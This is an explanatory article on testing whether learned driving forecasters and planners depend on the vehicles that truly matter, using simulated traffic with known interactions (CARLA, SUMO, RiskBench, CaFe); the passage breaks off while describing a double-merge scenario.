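# Testing whether learned driving models attend to the right vehicles, using simulated traffic with known interactions

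## What the tests ask and why they need simulated traffic

A learned driving model is a neural network that has learned from examples, rather than from hand-written rules, how traffic moves or how to drive. It receives the positions of nearby vehicles, sometimes dozens of them, although only a few affect what a sensible driver would do next. It is hard to check on real roads whether the model responds to those few, because there is no record of which drivers were reacting to which vehicles. Simulated traffic makes the check possible because the experimenter either writes the rules by which one vehicle reacts to another or can delete a vehicle and run the scene again.

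In *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) built a driving simulator scene in which one car follows another in the same lane while twenty more drive straight ahead in the outer lanes. The leader suddenly stops, and the follower has to slow down. Only the leader matters to the follower. A network that accurately predicts the follower's slowdown may have used the leader's braking, or it may have extended a deceleration that the follower had already begun. It may also have used one of the twenty outer-lane cars. If that car happened to be at a certain spot whenever the leader stopped in the training examples, its position predicts the slowdown just as well. All three methods can earn the same good score on test scenes that resemble the training scenes, but a network that relies on the outer-lane car may miss the slowdown when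 the leader brakes and that car is somewhere else.

### Forecasters, planners and their scores

A forecaster is a model that takes the recent track of every agent in the scene, sometimes with a map, and predicts the future track of one or more of them. An agent is any road user, usually a vehicle. On recorded traffic, Cao and colleagues gave their forecaster 40 time steps and had it predict the next 60. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose future the model predicts.

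Two distances serve as the usual score. If $y_t$ is the ego vehicle's true position at step $t$ and $\hat y_t$ the predicted one, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T\rVert .$$

A prediction that misses by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three successive steps has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres. Many forecasting models output several candidate tracks, and researchers then often report min-ADE and min-FDE, the smallest ADE and FDE among the candidates.

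A planner chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes one that works from a list of objects instead of camera images. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026), which later tested this planner, explains that it receives a box for each nearby road user, with position, heading and class, plus the speed limit, the intended route and a map of the road layout. It returns 20 path points one metre apart, which determine the steering, and eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart, two of which determine the speed. Researchers score planners either by measuring how far the plan is from what a human driver did in a recording, or by letting the planner drive in a simulator, measuring its progress and counting its infractions.

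None of these scores identifies the vehicles that the model used. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, cut every neighbouring agent out of Trajectron++, then a leading forecaster, and ran it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving from Boston and Singapore. Its min-ADE was 0.49 with the neighbours and 0.49 without them. On basketball players, whose movements depend much more on one another, the same cut raised the error from 4.86 to 6.62. So the architecture could learn interactions, and the driving data gave it little reason to. (An average can of course hide a few scenes in which the neighbours did matter.)

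Planners that score well in simulation have similar faults. PlanT 2.0 reached a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes, against 97.02 for the rule-based driver it learned to imitate. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still steered around it as if it were in the ego lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, the planner did not react. They also found that it used the ego vehicle's rotation as a sign that the road was clear. The rule-based driver began to turn out around an obstacle only when nothing was coming, so the planner sped up once the car had turned by 10 to 15 degrees, even if there was oncoming traffic.

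Displacement error can miss such habits altogether. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained planner and suppressed the agents that influenced its plan even though, judging by their position and motion, they could not have affected the drive. The error changed by less than 0.1 metre, partly because this planner relied on such agents only weakly on average. In individual frames, though, one of them could shift the plan as much as a vehicle that mattered.

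### Attention weights and internal representations

Many driving models contain attention layers, which produce a number for each vehicle that looks like a ready-made measure of its importance. The standard version comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The network represents each vehicle as a vector, a list of numbers. From the ego vehicle's vector it computes a query, and from every other vehicle's vector a key and a value, using multiplications that it learned in training. The layer then does the following:

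1. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives a similarity score, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. Without the division, long vectors would give large scores, and learning would slow to a crawl.
2. It applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They are positive and add up to one.
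3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. Cao and colleagues' forecaster uses the same steps without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so it has one weight for every pair of agents at every time step.

Here is the calculation for the follower and three other vehicles. The scores are invented. Each value is a single number, and a higher number means "brake harder". In a real network, each value would be a vector without such a simple meaning.

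| Vehicle | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.66 |
| Car in the next lane | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant car | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 2.66, all of it from the leader. Deleting the leader reduces the output to zero, so in this case the large weight identifies the vehicle that matters. But if all three values were 4, deleting the leader would have no effect, even though it receives two thirds of the attention. The output would be 4 either way, because the other two weights would grow to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they still add up to one.

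An attention weight is therefore a share in a mixture. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, it measures how strongly a layer mixes an object's information into the output's representation, which is different from the object's causal impact on the output. The two differ even more in real networks. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and each head runs the calculation above separately, so there are 64 weights for every pairing of an object with an output point. After one layer of mixing, the vector in the leader's position already contains information about the vehicles around it, so a later weight on "the leader" is partly a weight on them.

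A network's internal representation consists of the vectors it computes between input and output. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layout of a forecaster, in which an encoder $f$ compresses the observed scene $x$ into a representation $z = f(x)$ and a decoder $g$ turns $z$ into a predicted track $\hat y = g(z)$. No one assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in $z$. To find out what information they contain, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a known quantity from them. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed for the future positions of surrounding vehicles, each represented by 128 numbers in an early layer of the network.

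### Three questions that come apart

"Does the model attend to the right vehicles?" can mean any of these:

1. Does the model's output depend on the vehicles that truly matter?
2. Do its attention weights reveal which vehicles its output depends on?
3. Is information about the vehicles that matter present in its internal representation?

These are the questions of correct dependence, faithful attention and encoded information. A model can pass the test for one and fail the test for another, as some hypothetical planners in the braking scene show.

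A planner might brake whenever a delivery van stands at the kerb, because vans and braking went together in its training data. Nearly all its attention weight would be on the van. That attention would be faithful, since the van does drive the output, but the planner would be wrong to depend on it. Reading the weights would expose this fault. Guo and colleagues deliberately programmed a similar planner that brakes for mailboxes as well as for real hazards, to check whether their method finds the mailboxes.

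Another planner changes its plan only when the car ahead is deleted, but it gives most of its attention weight to a car in the next lane, whose contribution the later layers cancel. Its plan depends on the right car, but anyone who judged it by its attention weights would conclude that it doesn't.

The last planner has a representation from which a probe can recover the leader's position two seconds ahead almost perfectly. Its plan, however, comes from the ego vehicle's own speed and nothing else. The information is encoded and the output does not depend on it. (The reverse is harder to establish. If the plan does respond to the leader, some trace of the leader must pass through the network, but perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up.)

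Recent work tends to measure where a planner attends and what it relies on separately. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that its planner's attention falls disproportionately on the strip of road the car is about to cross. It then tests reliance by replacing selected features with an average and recomputing the trajectory. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez use changes in the planner's own output as the reference answer for attention. Their test therefore measures whether attention is faithful, and a planner that brakes for irrelevant objects could still pass it.

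### Why recordings cannot settle correct dependence

To judge whether a model depends on the right vehicles, one needs to know which vehicles those are. Rahimi and colleagues define the causal effect of vehicle $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y_{\varnothing} - y_{i} \rVert ,$$

where $y_{\varnothing}$ is the trajectory that the ego vehicle really takes, $y_i$ is the one it would have taken had vehicle $i$ been absent, and the bars stand for the average distance between the two, point by point. The matching quantity for the model, the relevance of the vehicle, is how far the model's output shifts when vehicle $i$ is missing from its input. A researcher can compute relevance on any recording, since the model will accept an edited scene as readily as the original.

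The causal effect cannot be measured from a recording. A recording contains $y_{\varnothing}$ but can never contain $y_i$, because nobody can send the same drivers through the same moment again with one car missing. Statisticians call this the impossibility of observing counterfactuals, and better sensors would not solve it. Deleting the leader from the file does not help either, because the follower's recorded track stays the same and still shows it braking, even though the road ahead is now empty.

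Comparing many moments with a leader to many moments without one does not help much either. When two cars approach a red light, the second slows down just after the first, but it might have slowed down in the same way had it been alone. More data of the same kind do not remove the difficulty. As Guo and colleagues point out, when a coincidence holds under all the recorded conditions, the data alone cannot distinguish it from a cause.

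Human judgement is the obvious substitute. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people review each scene in a large set of Waymo driving recordings and mark the agents that influenced the car's driving. An agent counted as causal if any of the five marked it, and on average 13% of the agents in a scene qualified. The labels are useful, but Roelofs and colleagues call them inherently subjective, and 24% of the causal agents were marked by only one labeller. They also did not expect labellers to trace chains of influence in ambiguous cases. In a queue of five cars, for example, the front car can eventually force the last driver to brake, but the labeller needed to mark only the car directly ahead of the last.

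A simulator avoids these problems because the experimenter can delete one vehicle and run the scene again with the same starting positions, speeds and goals. If any random numbers are also held fixed, every difference in the ego vehicle's trajectory comes from the deletion, including indirect effects through other vehicles. Rahimi and colleagues obtained their causal effects this way. The braking scene does not need a second run, because Cao and colleagues wrote the follower's rule themselves. The follower speeds up or slows down according to its distance from the leader, and the other twenty cars are not part of the rule.

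The same idea works for a planner that learned by imitation, if the driver it imitated is also a program. Testers can then rerun that driver without a given vehicle and see whether it drives differently. The result applies only to simulated drivers, which may be simpler than real ones. For example, a person following another car might watch the brake lights two cars ahead, but a simulated driver whose rule measures only the gap to the next car would not respond to them.

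## How simulated scenes are built so that the interactions are known

How well an experimenter knows the interactions in a simulated scene depends on what controls the vehicles. If a formula sets a vehicle's speed, the formula's inputs include everything the vehicle reacts to. A script specifies which vehicle is supposed to matter, which is nearly as informative if the drivers follow it. If a neural network trained on real traffic controls the vehicles, the interactions aren't specified in advance, and the experimenter has to work them out afterwards.

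### Vehicles that follow a formula

Rule-driven traffic usually rests on a car-following model, a formula that sets a vehicle's speed or acceleration from its own speed and the motion of the vehicle ahead. One common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. The follower's acceleration is

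$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the leader and $\Delta v$ the rate at which the follower is closing that gap. Each driver has a maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$, a preferred headway $T$ in seconds, and a gap $s_0$ to keep between stopped cars. The driver's desired gap is $s^*$. The first two terms in the bracket make the car speed up towards $v_0$, and the last makes it brake when $s$ is short compared with $s^*$.

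A follower is driving at its desired speed of 15 m/s, with a gap of 40 m to its leader. The parameters are $a$ = 1.5 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $T$ = 1.5 s and $s_0$ = 2 m. If the leader is also driving at 15 m/s, the follower's desired gap is 2 + 15 × 1.5 = 24.5 m. If the leader is standing still, the closing speed adds 65 m to the desired gap.

| Situation | Wanted gap $s^*$ | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
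| Stopped leader | 89.5 m | −7.5 m/s² |
| Leader at 15 m/s | 24.5 m | −0.56 m/s² |
| No leader | none | 0 |

Deleting the stopped leader therefore changes the follower's acceleration by 7.5 m/s². No other vehicle appears in the formula, so a car in the next lane has no direct effect, however close it is.

The formula still leaves some choices to the tester. The leader's effect fades with distance but never reaches zero. When both cars travel at the same speed with a gap of 200 m, the leader still reduces the follower's acceleration by 0.02 m/s², so the tester has to decide how small an effect counts as none. The formula also lists only direct effects. By the formula, the front car of a queue is irrelevant to the last driver, but it may turn out to be relevant if the tester deletes it and runs the scene again. Both answers are correct, so the tester has to specify which one the test uses.

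A different formula can also give a different answer for the same scene. SUMO, a traffic simulator, by default uses a rule that goes back to the physicist Stefan Krauß. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain that the follower computes the highest speed from which it could still stop safely if the leader began to brake. In the original version, with leader speed $V$, gap $g$ and headway $\tau$, this speed is

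$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{(b\tau)^2 + V^2 + 2bg}\, .$$

With the numbers from the example (and ignoring the 2 m between stopped cars), the safe speed behind the stopped leader is 10 m/s, so the follower has to slow down, as before. Behind the moving leader, the safe speed is 16.8 m/s. The follower's desired speed is only 15 m/s, so the moving leader does not affect it. A forecaster that ignored the moving leader would be right in Krauß traffic and slightly wrong in Intelligent Driver Model traffic. A tester therefore knows the interactions only for the particular formula used to simulate the traffic.

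Some planners learn from a driver that uses the same kind of formula. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, PlanT 2.0 imitates PDM-lite, a rule-based driver that uses the Intelligent Driver Model to choose its speed from the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. PDM-lite predicts collisions with other objects using a separate calculation of how cars move.

### What CARLO, CARLA and SUMO simulate

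The three simulators that matter most here differ in how much of the simulated world they supply. The simplest is *CARLO* ("CARLA - Low Budget"), from Stanford-ILIAD, a robotics lab at Stanford University. It is a two-dimensional world of cars and pedestrians that a program can advance one step at a time with little computation. The experimenter decides how the cars behave. Scenes such as Cao and colleagues' braking scene and their double merge need little more than this, since a few lines of code determine who reacts to whom.

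CARLA is a three-dimensional town. *CARLA* (2017) describes buildings, vegetation, traffic signs, vehicles and pedestrians, with adjustable weather, light and traffic density, and a set of sensors that the user can change. It can therefore test models that drive from camera images as well as models that receive a list of objects. Its background cars normally run on a module that CARLA's *Traffic Manager* documents. At every step the module does four things for each car:

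1. It lays out a path ahead, choosing at random wherever the road branches.
2. It looks for vehicles whose paths might overlap with this one and extends a box along each path to see whether they would really collide.
3. It checks for traffic lights, stop signs and junctions.
4. It computes the throttle, brake and steering.

The second step produces roughly a list of direct interactions. The experimenter can also guarantee that a chosen car ignores all other vehicles. But at simulated junctions without lights, cars go in order of arrival regardless of the traffic rules, so a car already in a roundabout may give way to one trying to enter. This unrealistic behavior would cause a forecasting model trained on real roundabouts to mispredict who waits for whom.

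SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) simulates city-scale traffic by moving each vehicle individually, with separate models for following, changing lanes and crossing intersections. Researchers can couple it to CARLA so that SUMO moves the surrounding traffic while the tested model drives a car in CARLA's town, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did for more than 80,000 scenes. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) uses SUMO to generate traffic around a vehicle driven by Autoware software. It freezes the traffic at one moment, then runs SUMO a few seconds further to get each object's true future path. It also leaves out objects beyond a certain driving distance, assuming they cannot affect the vehicle's decisions.

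When simulated cars change lanes and negotiate intersections, it becomes impractical to work out from the rules alone which vehicles influence which. A car might stay in its lane because of a vehicle that does not appear in its car-following formula. This is also impractical in ORCA, the crowd simulator that Rahimi and colleagues used, because each agent adjusts to many neighbours at once. The experimenter can still test a vehicle's influence by deleting it and running the scene again, provided that nothing else changes between the runs.

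This is difficult because simulated drivers are partly random. The *Randomness* page of SUMO's documentation explains that the program starts from a fixed seed, so the same input gives the same run every time. By default, though, drivers differ in how closely they keep to the speed limit, with a standard deviation of 10%, and each one also varies its speed at random as it drives. With a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and one-second steps, this noise can reduce a driver's speed by up to 0.75 m/s in a single step, which is more than the moving leader in the example slowed its follower.

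Fixing the random seed does not make two runs comparable if deleting a vehicle changes which random numbers the other vehicles are assigned. In the sumo-user mailing list's *remove randomness in simulation* thread, a user reported in 2022 that adding a second file of vehicles had changed the results for the first hour, although every vehicle in that file was due to depart later. A reply explained that SUMO reads at least one vehicle from each file at the start. SUMO draws a random speed preference for that vehicle, which shifts the draws for all the vehicles it reads afterward. Deleting a vehicle from a file could presumably shift the draws too. The ego vehicle's path would then change, and the experimenter would record a causal effect from the deleted vehicle even if the two had never interacted.

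The suggestion in the thread is to switch off the differences in speed preference, with the warning that all drivers then have exactly the same preferred speed, which makes the traffic unrealistic. Assigning each vehicle a preference in advance would avoid that problem. CARLA's traffic also has a deterministic mode, but it works only if the simulator and the controlling program advance in lockstep. Cars in CARLA turn at random, so a shift in the sequence of random numbers might send one down a different street. A simple way to check for a shift is to delete a vehicle on a road unconnected to the ego vehicle's. If the ego vehicle drives differently afterwards, the sequence has shifted.

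### Scripted events and designated hazards

Random traffic produces few interesting interactions per hour, so testers often arrange them. CARLA has a tool called Scenario Runner for manoeuvres that involve several vehicles. CARLA also works with Scenic, a programming language in which one description generates many variants of a scene. Testers then know about the interactions from the script.

*CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator in which users write such scripts as high-level instructions. A settings file lists the vehicles, where each one starts and what it should do, for example turn left at the next intersection and then merge into the left lane. The vehicles automatically brake for slower cars, follow bends and stop at red lights. A program can start the scene, change settings while it runs and log every vehicle's position and orientation in each frame,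 along with the colour of the traffic lights and the time since they last changed. Because the same file can play out identically twice, a user can also repeat a scene with a single action changed.

McDuff and colleagues used the simulator to make a dataset with known "causal links", together with a simpler toy version, but a link does not necessarily mean that one car affects the other. It joins a leader and a follower, two cars that received the same list of actions, with one starting ahead of the other. In the toy version, every car moves at a constant 2 pixels per frame, and the follower stays exactly 30 pixels behind the leader. The two cars move alike because they have the same instructions, and the follower does not react to the leader. Removing the leader would not change how the follower drives, so the leader's causal effect, in the sense of Rahimi and colleagues, is zero.

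The fuller version also has the opposite problem. Its cars brake for whatever is in front of them, so a follower may really react to its leader. But it may also react to a car it isn't linked to, and the labels omit those reactions.

McDuff and colleagues then tested whether two methods, Neural Relational Inference and V-CDN, could recover the links from the cars' movements. Both methods infer a graph of which cars influence which others and use it to predict motion. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that are reported). Both methods scored lower overall on the fuller traffic than on the toy version, and the links became harder to find as the number of cars rose. McDuff and colleagues attribute the drop to complications such as traffic lights, which change the distance between a leader and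 its follower. Missing labels may also explain some of the drop, because a method would lose points for correctly reporting that one car braked for another if that link was not labeled.

Another way to specify the interactions is to draw them as a diagram first. *CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) did this for three kinds of crash that its system learned to generate. In one, a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian from an approaching autonomous car. The diagram has an arrow from the parked vehicle to the car and includes one extra object that influences nothing. A vehicle can matter even if the driver doesn't brake for it. Here the car brakes for the pedestrian, but deleting the parked vehicle would let the car detect the pedestrian earlier, so the parked vehicle has a large causal effect.

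The arrows in these diagrams come from expert judgement, and they are correct only if the simulation behaves as they describe. Ding and colleagues' car slows down for any obstacle it detects within a certain range ahead. If the object that supposedly influences nothing came within that range, the car would presumably slow down for it too.

#### RiskBench

In *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined scripts with human drivers to produce 6,916 scenes in CARLA. A script might have the ego vehicle go straight through a four-way intersection while another car turns left. Two people then acted out the script, one driving the ego vehicle and the other controlling the road user designated as the risk. Kung and colleagues recorded both paths and replayed them with different weather and times of day. They also added other road users as distractions and kept them from interacting with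 the ego vehicle. Some scenes contain a crash or an obstacle such as a construction zone, and others contain no risk.

The distraction labels are the most reliable because the distractions were added after the ego vehicle's path was recorded, so they cannot have influenced it. A careful driver might still have slowed down for some of them had they been there at the time. The label for the designated risk is a little less certain, because the person driving the ego vehicle was following a script and could have begun to brake before the risk was visible. The scene is a recording, so it cannot be rerun without the risk to check.

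Kung and colleagues tested ten methods for identifying the risk, with two distance limits for the simplest rule. They measured F1 over all the test scenes. For each method, they also hid the unflagged objects from a learned planner and counted how often it crashed, both in scenes where it should give way to another road user and in scenes with an obstacle. The table gives these results in per cent and omits the 5-metre distance rule, which had an F1 of 30.0.

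| What the planner sees | F1 | Crashes when giving way | Crashes with obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the designated risk | – | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| An object picked at random | 15.1 | 7.7 | 48.1 |
| Everything within 10 m | 53.6 | 6.2 | 26.4 |
| Kalman filter | 46.7 | 6.9 | 41.8 |
| Social-GAN | 46.0 | 10.0 | 55.3 |
| MANTRA | 45.4 | 9.3 | 56.7 |
| QCNet | 46.4 | 10.0 | 57.2 |
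| DSA | 46.8 | 0.8 | 38.5 |
| RRL | 48.6 | 1.2 | 54.3 |
| BP | 16.6 | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| BCP | 33.4 | 9.7 | 39.4 |

The second row supports the labels. A planner that saw only the designated risk hardly ever crashed when it had to give way, so the label captured nearly everything the planner needed. In obstacle scenes, the label left out more of what the planner needed from the full view.

The rule that flags everything within 10 metres has the highest F1. The Kalman filter, Social-GAN, MANTRA and QCNet forecast paths and flag any road user whose path overlaps with the ego vehicle's. QCNet was much better at forecasting than the older methods, but no better at finding the risk. Kung and colleagues attribute this to the overlap check, because when the ego vehicle slows down, its predicted path becomes too short to cross anyone else's. DSA and RRL learned to anticipate collisions from video. Using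 them led to few crashes when the ego vehicle had to give way, but to many when there were obstacles.

BP is the method most relevant to attention. It predicts whether something is influencing the ego vehicle's behaviour and, if so, selects the object with the highest attention score. Its F1 of 16.6 is barely above that of random picking, mainly because it missed most of the risks. BP selects no object unless it first predicts an influence, so the low F1 combines errors in that prediction with errors in the attention scores. In giving-way scenes it found only 16% of the risks, but 36% of the objects it selected were correct, against 9.5% for random picking, so the attention scores contained some information. BCP, which identifies risks by causal inference, found more of them but still only 29% in those scenes.

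The methods' risk identifications also changed from frame to frame. QCNet identified the risk consistently in 50.2% of cases over the last second before the critical moment, and in 18.5% over the last three seconds. For BP, the figures were 4.2% and 1.9%.

More recent benchmarks define hazards more strictly. *VLADriveBench* (2026), which compares the written reasoning of driving models with their actions, uses CARLA scenes with exactly one critical feature each, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, so there is little doubt about what the car should react to. To test whether a model picks out the right vehicles, a scene also needs plenty of vehicles that do not matter, or a model that reacts to everything will pass.

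### Learned traffic that follows instructions

Scripted and formula-driven cars rarely behave like people, so researchers have trained neural networks on recorded traffic to move all the vehicles in a scene. In some of these simulators, a test engineer can tell vehicle A to cut in late ahead of vehicle B and give B no instructions, to see how B responds.

*CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) found that B often responds too early. It slows down and opens a gap while A is still driving straight ahead, because information about A's instruction has reached the part of the network that moves B. The paper calls this intent leakage. In some designs, every vehicle's controller receives the text for the whole scene. In others, each instruction goes to only one vehicle, but the vehicles can attend to one another's planned movements, which the instructions have already shaped.

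An early reaction makes the scene unsuitable for testing. Suppose A begins to cut in at second 5 but B begins to brake at second 3. Nothing in the scene up to second 3 indicates that B will brake, so a forecaster that sensibly predicts B will carry on gets a bad score. During training, it may learn to rely on an unrelated car, which is the habit the test is meant to detect. Deleting A and rerunning the scene would not expose the problem, because B would no longer brake early and A would seem to have a genuine causal effect at second 3. By the time A does cut in, the gap may also be so large that B no longer needs to react.

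Tung and colleagues define a simulator without this fault as causally faithful. Let $m_i$ be the next movement of vehicle $i$, and let $H$ be everything that has visibly happened so far, together with the map and the traffic lights. Let $R$ be the random numbers and $I_1, \dots, I_n$ the instructions to the $n$ vehicles, some of which may be empty. The simulator is causally faithful if, for every vehicle and every step,

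$$P(m_i \mid H, R, I_1, \dots, I_n) = P(m_i \mid H, R, I_i).$$

Given what has happened on the road ($H$) and B's own instruction, B's behaviour must not depend on A's instruction. B may still anticipate what A will do. If A drifts towards the lane marking, the drift is part of $H$, and B may brake for it.

Checking this by removing A's instruction would not work, because A would then drive differently and B would be right to respond. The paired replay test gets around the difficulty as follows:

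1. The simulator runs the scene with all the instructions and records how every vehicle moves.
2. It runs the scene again from the same start with the same random numbers but no instructions. The instructed vehicles replay their recorded movements from the first run.
3. The tester compares the positions of the uninstructed vehicles in the two runs.

B sees A do the same thing in both runs. In a causally faithful simulator, B therefore moves identically at the first step, which makes the visible history identical at the second step, and so on to the end. Any difference in B's motion between the runs is leakage.

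Tung and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recorded driving, with 32 runs each. They counted the moving, uninstructed vehicles within 30 metres that ended up more than half a metre from their position in the other run. The last column gives the simulators' scores on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic.

| Design | Displaced after 1 s | After 4 s | After 8 s | Realism |
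| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All vehicles receive all instructions | 22.2% | 69.2% | 82.7% | 0.7651 |
| Vehicles attend to one another's plans | 0.1% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.7628 |
| ECoSim | 0.1% | 7.1% | 22.6% | 0.7685 |
| CaFe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7631 |

Existing designs displaced between 23% and 83% of the nearby uninstructed vehicles by the end of the eight seconds. ECoSim is the only published simulator tested unmodified. The first two rows are Tung and colleagues' reconstructions of how information flows in published systems, built on a common network so that nothing else differs. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the 83% comes from a reconstruction and may not be the exact figure for any system in use. The realism score did not reflect the fault, since the design with by far the most leakage scored slightly higher than CaFe.

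CaFe prevents leakage by computing two sets of plans. The vehicles carry out the private plans, which take each vehicle's own instruction into account. The public plans come from the same network without instructions, so they contain only what an observer could expect from the movements so far. When B's part of the network attends to A, the query comes from B's private plan, and the key and value come from A's public plan. The network makes new plans every simulated second, based on what the vehicles have actually done.

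#### The ghost test

To train CaFe, Tung and colleagues used a "ghost test" to label which movements in 531,099 recorded scenes were reactions, and to what. Whenever a vehicle slows down, waits or changes lane, the test launches an imaginary copy of it from the same position. The copy returns to the speed the vehicle had before (or, if it was waiting, to the speed it reached later) and follows the path as if nothing were in the way. The first road user the copy runs into counts as the cause, provided it reached the meeting point before the real vehicle did in the recording. If the copy reaches a red light first, the light counts as the cause. The test launches further copies every second until the reaction ends. Scenes contained an average of 10.2 reactions, 1.6 of them to red lights.

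This is better than labelling by closeness, because it leaves out cars that pass nearby without getting in the copy's way. But it still infers causes from the geometry of recorded paths. The other road users keep to those paths, even though they might have reacted to the copy. The method also misses anyone who made the driver slow down out of caution but whom the copy never meets, such as a child on the pavement. The labels are therefore good guesses at causes, but less certain than labels calculated from a formula.

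CaFe's guarantee covers only the path from one vehicle's instruction to another vehicle's movement. B is still a neural network trained on recordings, and it may brake for the wrong car for the same reasons as any forecaster. The definition also allows vehicles to share random numbers, so two of them can coordinate without either responding to what the other has visibly done. To find out which vehicles B reacts to in such traffic, an experimenter still has to delete vehicles one at a time and rerun the scene.

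The vehicles also do not reliably follow their instructions, whereas a car scripted to cut in would do so every time. CaFe's vehicles began the instructed behaviour within a second of the intended time in 40.8% of cases. The same network without any language reached 38.0%, since many of the instructions describe what the vehicle was likely to do anyway.

### Certainty against realism

In general, the more a simulated driver resembles a person, the less the experimenter knows about what it is reacting to, but some kinds of realism reduce that knowledge less than others.

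Treiber and colleagues gave the Intelligent Driver Model the measured flow and speed at the two ends of freeway sections up to 13 km long, and it reproduced the main patterns of congestion in between. This is good evidence that the formula captures how drivers behave in aggregate, but little evidence about which vehicles an individual driver watches. A formula in which each driver responds only to the car directly ahead could produce the right jams even if real drivers also looked two cars ahead.

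Unrealistically, SUMO's default drivers do not crash if they start from a safe state and keep their standard settings. Erdmann and Wagner call this a "show-stopper" for research on traffic safety. SUMO can add errors in how drivers perceive the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap to it, but Erdmann and Wagner warn that such errors are almost impossible to measure in real drivers, so the modeller has to guess them. McDuff and colleagues also concede that CausalCity is far from simulating how drivers really behave.

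Preventing leakage, by contrast, had almost no effect on realism. CaFe scored 0.7631 against 0.7628 for the same network with leaks, and its vehicles collided less often. Removing the vehicles' ability to anticipate one another did make the simulation worse. A version that gave them only the movements so far, with no public plans, was just as free of leakage, but its realism score fell to 0.7475 and its collision rate was 10.4%, against 4.8% for CaFe.

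This trade-off also affects how a tester should interpret a failure. A forecaster trained on Intelligent Driver Model traffic should not rely on a car in the next lane, because no driver in its training data ever reacted to one. If a forecaster trained on real traffic relies on that car in the same scene, it may have learned something true about how people drive that the formula leaves out.

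## The double-merge and halting-car experiments

In a 2022 study, Cao and colleagues scripted the braking scene and another in which two cars swap lanes. They wanted to test the idea that a forecaster probably shouldn't constantly switch its attention between vehicles, because drivers don't. The scripts determined which car mattered, so the researchers could check whether a forecaster trained on this idea gave that car most of its attention weight. With recorded movements, researchers could only plot the weights and judge by eye whether they looked sensible.

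### Social Attention, the starting point

Cao and colleagues set out to improve a forecaster designed for pedestrians. In *Social Attention*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) objected to earlier methods that let only nearby people affect one another. In their example, two people walk towards each other from opposite ends of a long hallway. If one starts to run, the other will adjust long before they are close. Their network therefore computes an attention weight for every other person in the scene, at any distance.

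They tested the network on five sets of recorded crowds, giving it 3.2 seconds of movement and having it predict the next 4.8. Its ADE averaged 0.30 metres, compared with 0.37 for Social LSTM, which considers only people within a fixed neighbourhood, and 0.39 for a network that handled each pedestrian separately.

Vemula and colleagues' network had the lowest error of the three models, but they judged that it sometimes attended to the wrong people. They plotted its weights for six situations and considered three of the plots right. In two others, the network gave a high weight to people who were too far away to have any influence and ignored people close by. In the last, it gave three moving people equal weights although one was clearly more important.

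Social Attention's weights may fluctuate because of how it scales similarity scores. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, as is standard, but also multiplies it by the number of other people. With vectors of 64 numbers and 21 other people, the score is multiplied by 21/8, or about 2.6, instead of 1/8. If two people's dot products differ by 1, the person with the higher one gets 14 times the weight of the other, compared with 1.13 times in a standard layer. A small change between time steps could therefore move most of the weight to someone else. Cao and colleagues left out both factors in their own layer, but they also considered fluctuating attention a general fault of existing models.

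### The two scripts

The lane-swapping scene, Double Merge, has 22 cars and runs as follows:

1. Two main cars drive in neighbouring lanes, one further ahead than the other. Each wants to move into the other's lane.
2. The front car changes lanes while the rear car waits.
3. When the front car has finished, the rear car changes lanes.
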